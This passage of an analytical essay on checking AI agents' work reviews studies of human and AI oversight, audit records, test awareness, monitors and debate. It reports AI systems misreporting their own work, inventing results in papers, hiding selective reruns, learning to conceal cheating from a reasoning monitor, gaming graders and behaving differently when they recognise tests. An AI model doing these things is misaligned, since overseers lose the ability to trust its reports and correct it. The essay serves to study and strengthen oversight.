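People did something beyond running the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, so if effort is the measure, oversight took place 92% of the time. Most misses happened because nobody tried anything that could have exposed the defect. In 35 tasks, people ran a targeted check that revealed evidence of the defect, and they fixed it in 26 of those.

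One task was to add up gym members' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A charge followed by an equal refund reveals the fault, because the total should be zero and isn't. Asking the agent to "check the code" leaves the choice of test to the agent, which had already overlooked the refunds. One participant did better on a different task by noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and lower-case letters, although the instructions required the program to treat them alike.

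The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the team planted. People fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts. Another program, meant to merge overlapping gym classes, also merged back-to-back ones, and people fixed that defect in only one of 12 attempts. To expose it, someone had to try a class that began exactly when another ended. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

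After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. They checked beyond the supplied tests in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first. The study can't separate the effect of seeing the results from that of practice.

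A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, and the two groups did not get the same mix of tasks. Fading alertness alone would not explain a rate that low, because people who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39%. The correct task may have reassured people, or those six may have been unlucky or less skilled.

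### AI auditors that pass on alarms

Some organisations might hand this reviewing to another AI system. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested that idea in a simulated supply chain of six companies, from the certification of raw materials to a shop's intake of the goods. An AI agent handled each company's step and filed a report, including any problem it had noticed and the step where it thought the problem had started. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Arslan also ran each case without the defect. GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents in one version of the chain and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other.

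A different model, Qwen3-30B, acted as the auditor and had to name the step where the defect had entered. It worked either from the agents' reports and the initial paperwork or from the raw documents of the same cases. In a third version, Arslan gave it the reports without the clause that stated the agent's opinion about where the problem had started. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the auditor named the right step. The agents' opinion counts as right for a case if at least one agent in the chain named the true step.

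| Agents' opinion | Full reports | Opinion deleted | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, right | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, right | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When the auditor had the full reports of agents that were wrong, it found the right step much less often than the 20% expected from picking one of the five steps at random. From the raw documents, it found the right step in most of the same cases. Deleting a single clause recovered much of the loss, so the problem was largely that the auditor adopted the agents' opinion.

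Deleting the agents' opinions lowered the auditor's accuracy when the agents were right. For the GPT chain, accuracy rose by about 41 points when the agents were wrong and fell by about 15 when they were right, so the deletion raises overall accuracy if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time (14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2)). The break-even point for the Claude chain is about 25%. Its agents were wrong in 27% of the cases, close to that point, and the deletion left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged. An organisation can use the same arithmetic to decide what its own auditor should see, but it first has to measure how often its agents are right.

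Arslan ruled out several other explanations. One was that the rest of a report might still have named the true step, but excluding those cases left the gain unchanged for the GPT chain and reduced it from 27 to 20 points for the Claude chain. Another was that the model had changed between test days, but rerunning the two kinds of report in random order gave nearly the same results. The stronger auditors GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, and the deletion improved them by 8.5 to 39 points when the agents were wrong. In a simulated software company's supply chain, the improvement was larger, and the deletion did no clear harm when the agents were right.

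The deletion test was not part of the original plan. Arslan had set out to test whether agents that share responsibility speak up less as a chain gets longer, and found no such effect. But Arslan fixed the procedures for the stronger auditors and the software chain before collecting their results, which agree with the earlier ones.

The auditor was also poor at rejecting false alarms. In cases with no defect, Arslan told it that there might be nothing wrong. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT cases and 62.6% of the Claude cases. When no agent had raised an alarm, it made no allegation in any of 7,996 cases. Arslan concludes that the auditor relays the agents' alarms more than it checks them.

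The 7,996 silent cases are weaker support for this conclusion than they look, because they contained no defect and the auditor correctly reported none. Cases with a real defect that every agent had missed would better test whether the auditor can discover a problem on its own. The false alarms are stronger evidence, because the auditor's answer changed with the agents' reports while the facts stayed the same. Its answer also changed with the instructions. When an earlier version stated that a defect existed, the auditor agreed in most of the defect-free cases where the agents had been silent.

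### Reports and records

The agents in Arslan's experiment at least tried to describe what they had seen. But an agent's report on its own work can contain things that never happened, like Copilot's invented provenance report. Here, a record means something produced outside the tool, such as a log that other software writes.

False reports are common in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that tests or an upload had succeeded. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of corrections and objections fell. The count includes only false reports that developers noticed and complained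 about, so it misses silent errors.

Research papers are long self-reports, and AI agents now write them. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents carry out research projects and write 117 computer science papers, and kept the agents' code, results files and logs. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, got the highest scores from an AI reviewer that was given only the manuscripts. Its papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading machine learning conference. When other AI reviewers could also open the files, its average was 0.85 points lower.

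Part of that drop may have come from using different reviewers. The team's own inspection is more direct evidence, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found that the paper did not match the agent's own code or results in 5% of cases for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. Some papers reported comparisons with other methods that the agent had never run. Careful reading would not reliably expose these, since an invented comparison can look just like a real one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in AI research. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. Audits with records of how the work was done were right 81.5% of the time.

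Write-ups can also mislead mainly by what they leave out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no real improvement.

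Both models' write-ups implied more success than that. When progress stalled, the models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If the scores of identical runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even though the method hasn't improved. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's didn't mention them.

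The write-ups also described the new techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had little effect or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye point out that this was not directly untrue, so a reviewer could have checked each sentence of the description against the code and found nothing wrong. The transcripts revealed the omissions because they contained the models' reasoning about where their ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the published technique, based its method on that technique without giving credit. But while working on its method, it had searched the code it was given for the technique's abbreviation, SDPO.

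A transcript contains two kinds of evidence. The commands and their results come from software, so they are records in the sense used here. A model's remarks about its reasons are still its own account, even if it made them privately. Fable 5's remark about fishing is believable because it counts against the model's own result and fits the recorded reruns. A remark that a rerun was necessary to fix a bug would need more support. Owen and Bye do not claim to know whether the models were cheating, confused or simply inconsistent. They could exclude the inflated gains without knowing which, because the reruns were in the record.

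### What to keep

Investigators have long kept records for readers who might not believe them. Posts disappear, so investigators save a copy as soon as they find one, and often have a public web archive save another. A sceptic has less reason to doubt the archive's copy, because the investigator couldn't have edited it. Investigators also compute a hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was first computed, but not that the file was genuine then. Investigators also keep search logs and lists of steps so that another person can repeat the work.

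Each of these has an equivalent for AI agents:

| Investigators keep | Overseers of an agent can keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| An archived copy of a post | The raw transcript, stored where the agent can't edit it | What the agent received and wrote |
| A hash of the file | A hash of the code that a test ran on | Whether the test applies to the final version |
| A search log | A log of tool calls, written by other software | Whether the agent ran the search or test it reported |
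| Steps that others can repeat | Code and data that others can run | Whether the result appears again |

An agent can easily pass the tests, change the code again and then report the earlier pass. To prevent this, Gao counted a repair as complete only if the latest passing results carried the hash of the final code. Arslan kept a hash of the agents' instructions, so that any later change to the wording can be detected, and published the starting values from which a program can regenerate every case.

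Publishing such records lets outsiders disagree with a verdict on good grounds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. Because they had a stake in their own approach, some readers may suspect that they were too harsh. Those readers can examine the work themselves, since the team released the agents' logs and code along with the expert reviews.

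Records have to stand up to a sceptic, and they also have to be protected from the agent. If an agent can write to the folder that holds its logs or test results, it can damage them by mistake, and a reviewer can no longer treat them as independent. The same is true if an AI reviewer has permission to edit. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewers read-only access for this reason.

### When a record doesn't help

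A complete log can be too long for anyone to read, and using AI to read it means relying again on an assistant that may be wrong. Tang and colleagues had to shorten the agents' longer messages before a language model could analyse the sessions. In very long sessions, they kept only about 500 characters of each such message, half from the start and half from the end, so a false statement in the middle could be cut. Even where the log showed that an agent had misreported its work, the cause remained unclear in about 48% of cases, often because the log did not include the project files that would have explained it.

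People miss errors in short documents too. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in scientific manuscripts, and training helped little. Research records are also often missing or incomplete. In a 2018 study cited in the same review, researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26% of them.

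A reader short of time can start from the agent's claim instead of the top of the log. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, the relevant entry is the last test run after the last code change. If it reports an improvement, the reader can count its runs and compare the total with the number of runs given in the write-up. These searches take minutes even in a huge log, because the reader knows what the log should contain if the report is true. They won't reveal problems the reader hasn't thought of, and most of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* escaped for that reason.

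Repeating a procedure also repeats any error in it. Gao reran Django's flush test with extra logging and got all the earlier results again, including the passes for Qwen's faulty patch. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Two laboratories that run the same broken task on the same model may well get the same score, but their agreement is no evidence that the task measures what it should. Anyone who retested Fable 5's best checkpoint would probably get much the same score as Fable 5 did. Training several new models with its technique and reporting every score would show how much of the result was luck.

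## Do these practices scale to evaluating capable models?

A competent programmer can find the fault in a gym's billing code in minutes, and a fact-checker can usually trace a press photograph fairly quickly. Evaluators of the most capable AI models often have to judge work that would take a specialist days. The investigators' habits should still help them if five conditions hold:

1. The overseer can find out the truth without relying on the assistant.
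2. Checking a piece of work costs less than doing it.
3. Nothing has shaped the errors to get past the check.
4. There is a second judge whose errors have different causes.
5. People can check enough of the work to find the faults that matter.

Each condition can hold for one kind of work and fail for another, even when the same model does both.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. At ten lines a minute, one person would need more than 14 working years to read the longer version.

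Nobody has to read a proof that Lean has checked. Lean's core is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, no matter how convincing the step looks. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The amount they have to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

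All five conditions hold here. The checker doesn't rely on Claude's word, and persuasive writing can't change its result. Running it takes far less work than finding the proof. It checks every line, and anyone who distrusts it can run a separately written checker.

A recommendation to pursue one research direction instead of another may fail all five. It may take years to learn whether the recommendation was right, and finding out could mean pursuing both directions. Until then, reviewers can judge only how good the argument sounds, and a second reviewer may share the first one's assumptions. There may also be too many such recommendations for people to examine. Most of the work models do falls between these two cases.

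### Finding the truth without the assistant

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year.

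METR can still tell whether a model has completed one of these tasks, but it is running short of human results to compare the model with. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the tasks were ten times longer, the same plan would take 32,000 hours.

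On some tasks no person succeeded, so METR had to estimate how long a person would need. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's data are much better evidence for the trend than for any one model's horizon.

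Someone deciding whether a model has crossed a capability limit needs to know the model's capability level. In March 2026, Cotra estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a safety rule had applied to models with time horizons above 24 hours, that estimate couldn't have settled whether the rule covered Opus 4.6.

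Tasks that call for judgement have no answer key. In one METR task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year ago. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "useful" meant something stricter than passing the bar. Either way, the score is the opinion of a few specialists, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

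Overseers can still judge work of a kind they do themselves. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, yet people at Epoch could see that their work fell short. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly found that the company's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

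This kind of judging works only while the model is less skilled than the judge. Once the model is as skilled, judges may not be able to tell a sound answer from one with an error beyond their knowledge. They can then use questions that someone else has already answered, as Epoch did when it compared models' ideas with a training technique the models had not seen. The supply of such questions is limited because people have to answer them first.

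### When checking costs less than doing

The effort needed to evaluate work depends on the easiest check that can distinguish good work from bad. An easy check nearly always exists, but it may not reveal the difference. A reviewer can read a research proposal in an hour, for example, but a bad proposal can read as well as a good one.

| Work | Cheapest check that could expose an error | Cost compared with doing the work |
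|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Run the checker and read the theorem's statement | Tiny |
| A faster version of a program | Run both versions on many inputs and time them | Usually small |
| A claim that a new method improves training | Train several models with it and report every score | Less thinking, but perhaps as much computing |
| A choice between research directions | Pursue both | More than pursuing one |

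Models have been improving fastest on work near the top of this table. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can verify answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning to reward models for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

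This is partly good news for overseers, because models are most likely to outdo people on work that a computer can check. Slow progress on other work is harder to interpret, because models may be weaker at research judgement or graders may be missing some of the improvement. We can't separate these explanations using the specialists' scores on METR's evaluation-design task.

An overseer can make a model's work easier to check by asking for it in a different form, such as mathematics with a formal proof or a legal conclusion with quotations and page numbers. Fact-checkers wanted timestamps from their tools for the same reason. Such requests help with the parts of a project that have definite answers, such as whether an experiment ran and what it measured. But someone still has to decide whether the experiment was worth running, and dividing a project into checkable parts can leave out the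 question that matters, as happened when GPT-5-mini divided up the gardening tutor's conversation.

### Errors that training has shaped

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval could make wrong answers harder to catch. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Some faulty programs passed the tests the judges wrote, and the programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

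The models were small, and judges with more time might have done better. Still, the result is worse than if training had merely removed the errors that people notice. In that case, raters would catch a smaller share of the errors, but fewer wrong answers would get through. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. Eighty of the errors are obvious, and raters catch 90% of them. The other 20 are persuasive, and raters catch 20% of those. The raters miss 24 errors in total. If training then removes 70 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the raters' catch rate drops from 76% to 43%, but they miss only 17 errors.

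In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the models became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. If the raters in this example approved another 24 of the 100 original errors, the number they missed would double to 48.

The same problem can arise when an AI system does the checking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the written reasoning of another, which often planned openly to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised such plans during training, the second model learned to go on cheating without writing down its intention, and the monitor was no longer useful.

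Ordinary users can reward misleading answers as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. It also cites a study in which users of Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that had moved their beliefs, values or actions further from reality. Developers who trained a model on such ratings would reward it for this harm.

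An investigator often catches a forger with a check the forger did not expect. The maker of the Evin prison clip got the gates right but reused pictures that anyone could find in a 2021 article. Evaluators can similarly keep one check out of training, so that training never rewards the model for passing it.

A check loses some of its value if developers keep revising a model until it passes, even if they never use the check as a reward. If each faulty version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten passes. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed, just as a reader of Fable 5's write-up needed to know about its reruns.

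### Models that recognise a test

A photograph, even a planted fake, stays the same when an investigator examines it, but a model can behave well because it has recognised a test. A good result may therefore not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its published report on the model, includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked to distinguish evaluations from records of real use, Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. When it wasn't asked, Opus 4.8 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.3% of cases in one sabotage evaluation and 1.2% in another. These last two figures count only what the model wrote, so it may have recognised more tests.

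Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 79% of both kinds of situation correctly, it will misbehave in about 1% of tests and 4% of real situations. At 99% accuracy, it would misbehave in 0.05% of tests and almost 5% of real situations. This hypothetical model deliberately behaves differently when tested, and the institute's figures don't show that Opus 4.8 does that.

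Anthropic looked for such a difference by suppressing patterns in Opus 4.8's internal activity that seemed to represent being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, and it more often deceived without being prompted to and left out important information. Anthropic took this to mean that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. But suppressing a meaningless control pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much as suppressing one of the real patterns. The change in behaviour may therefore have come partly from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness of the test.

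Evaluators can make tests more realistic or look at real use. Opus 4.8 rated transcripts of real sessions as more realistic than fully simulated ones, so tests built from real sessions should be better. Anthropic also monitored trial deployments of Opus 4.8 and found that the model occasionally bypassed a network restriction. Such monitoring avoids much of what makes tests artificial, but evaluators may find a fault only after it has caused harm.

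Another option is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that the results were not misleading. This method depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, its written reasoning included guesses about what a grader would reward, even where that differed from the task's purpose. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs that the model was adapting to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. Anthropic considers some of these harmless, and the two figures come from different methods, but the second suggests that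 reading the text alone may miss some cases.

### The model that helped with its own evaluation

A second judge is least independent when it is the model under evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured, but said it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals. This is somewhat reassuring, though any evidence from tools the model had helped debug would not be independent of the model.

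An evaluation can still be valid when the model is used this way, because people can check its bug fixes. They can read the changed code and run the repaired software on an older model whose scores they know and on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If the software gives the expected results, it probably has no general fault. These tests would not expose a change that affects only the new model's scores, so someone who didn't write the fix should review any code that treats models differently.

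Anthropic relied heavily on related models to evaluate Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored how closely the new model followed the company's written principles. In the automated audit of about 2,600 sessions, the investigators were Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might inherit that model's biases, and it tested for favouritism by checking whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. This test could reveal a preference for the label but not mistakes that both models make, which work like that of Goel and colleagues gives good reason to expect.

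A related model can still be useful as a critic. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 card and access to internal discussions about it. Mythos Preview found the draft mostly accurate but pointed out that no evaluation tested whether Opus 4.8 had gamed its training. People can confirm that criticism by checking the list of evaluations. The model's general approval is much weaker evidence because nobody can check it that way.

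Anthropic also relied on human judgment, basing its conclusion about how autonomously Opus 4.6 could do research mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. The employees' mistakes probably have different causes from a model's, but they all worked for Anthropic and perhaps had many of the same experiences with the model. Two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, tested Opus 4.8 with fewer scenarios than Anthropic used. A third, Apollo Research, couldn't reach a meaningful conclusion about Opus 4.6's alignment because the model so often recognised its tests.

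An outside evaluator's evidence can still depend on the company it evaluates. METR (2026) concluded that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on its own test result from one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card.

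METR had far more internal information for a later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. This is much better than a silent omission, and a company may have good reasons to keep research methods secret, but readers can't retrace the argument as they could with a published geolocation. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

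A second organisation could inspect the same redacted material under the same confidentiality terms and reach its own conclusion before seeing METR's. Readers would still have to trust both organisations, but they would no longer depend on one group's interpretation.

### How many transcripts people would have to read

Suppose an evaluator wants to find a fault by reading randomly chosen transcripts of a model's work. If a share p of the transcripts contains the fault, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that has to be 5% or less:

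n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

A quick approximation is 3/p. The table also covers a reader who notices only 39% of the faults they read, the share of silent defects that people fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. For that reader, 0.39p replaces p in the formula.

| Share of transcripts with the fault | Needed if the reader notices every fault | Needed if the reader notices 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 767 |
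| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,680 |

At ten minutes each, reading 299 transcripts takes about 50 hours, and reading 2,995 takes about 500. An organisation that releases a major model can manage either. If the reader misses most faults, finding one that occurs in 0.1% of transcripts takes 1,280 hours, or about eight months of work for one person. Anthropic reported grader speculation at about that rate in Opus 4.8's training.

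A model can have faults that don't appear in a sample of its transcripts. If 299 transcripts contain none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. In a service that handles ten million conversations a day, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 100,000 faulty conversations a day. Some faults matter even when they are too rare for a sample of this size to detect reliably. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one transcript in a million, the evaluator would need about three million transcripts.

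Readers may also become worse at noticing faults over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention. They connect it to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that maintains their skills. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't show how much these measures would help.

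Evaluators can read fewer transcripts by choosing ones where the fault is more likely, such as those in which an agent had permission to delete files. An AI monitor can also select transcripts for them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are faulty, and a monitor flags 80 of those along with 2% of the sound ones. Nearly 4% of the roughly 2,080 flagged transcripts are then faulty. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault, a careful reader would need to read 77 flagged transcripts, compared with 2,995 chosen at random.

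But the monitor leaves 20 faulty transcripts among the roughly 98,000 it didn't flag. A person would have to read nearly 15,000 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. If the monitor always misses a certain kind of fault, reading only the flagged transcripts will never reveal it. So evaluators also need to read some unflagged transcripts and plant known faults to see which ones the monitor misses. A small random sample can still catch a fault that the monitor never flags, if the fault is common.

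Finding faults is only part of the job, because somebody also has to review work before others rely on it. Suppose agents complete 100 tasks a day that would each take a person 27 hours. Even if a proper review takes only a tenth of that time, the reviews would need about 34 people working eight-hour days. An organisation with three reviewers would fall behind on the first day.

### AI critics

An AI critic makes checking easier by pointing to a specific flaw that a person can confirm. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. They also found that models could sometimes recognise a poor answer but not explain what was wrong with it. A critic with this limitation may correctly rate an answer as poor but give people no specific flaw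 to check.

CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, outperformed individual reviewers but sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. A false report does little harm if the reviewer can run the program and see that it works. It does more harm in a research argument, where dismissing a mistaken objection might take a day. Evaluators also learn little when a critic finds no faults, unless they have measured how many known faults it misses.

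The monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment was a kind of critic, and it lost much of its value once the researchers trained the monitored model against it. If developers train a model on a critic's findings and also use that critic as an independent check, they should expect the remaining errors to be ones the critic tends to miss.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Each debater can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, which narrows the dispute to one claim that the judge can check. The judge therefore doesn't have to follow the whole argument.

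The proposal has a basis in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is much larger. Roughly, perfect debaters narrow the dispute to the one step that matters, so the judge only has to check that step. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a human judge can be wrong even about a single step.

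Debate experiments have produced encouraging results when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges answered 88% of questions about stories correctly after reading a debate, compared with 60% without one. Only the debaters could read the stories, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine, so the judges could rely on some facts without trusting either side. The result is less informative about judges who have all the material but can't understand it, which is closer to the position of someone overseeing a more capable model.

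The main theoretical objection is that a dishonest debater can make an argument too long to refute. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't identify the faulty step. A judge who examines one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem under certain assumptions. One is that the answer doesn't depend on very small changes in how likely each step is, which we can't assume is true of a real research question.

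Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how often weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about 91% against the weaker one. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 10% of the time in a game about hidden backdoors in code. These were simplified games between models that are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, but the results suggest that success depends heavily on the size of the gap and on the task.

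More recent results with people are mixed too. DeepMind's raters did no better when they read two opposing arguments than when they worked alone, although the model that wrote the arguments hadn't been trained to debate. Replacing the human judge with a model would save time, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of METR's newest tasks, according to Newsroom America. That is evidence against relying on AI judges for open-ended questions that nobody can settle with a test, but it doesn't rule out using them for programming disputes, where they can run the code.
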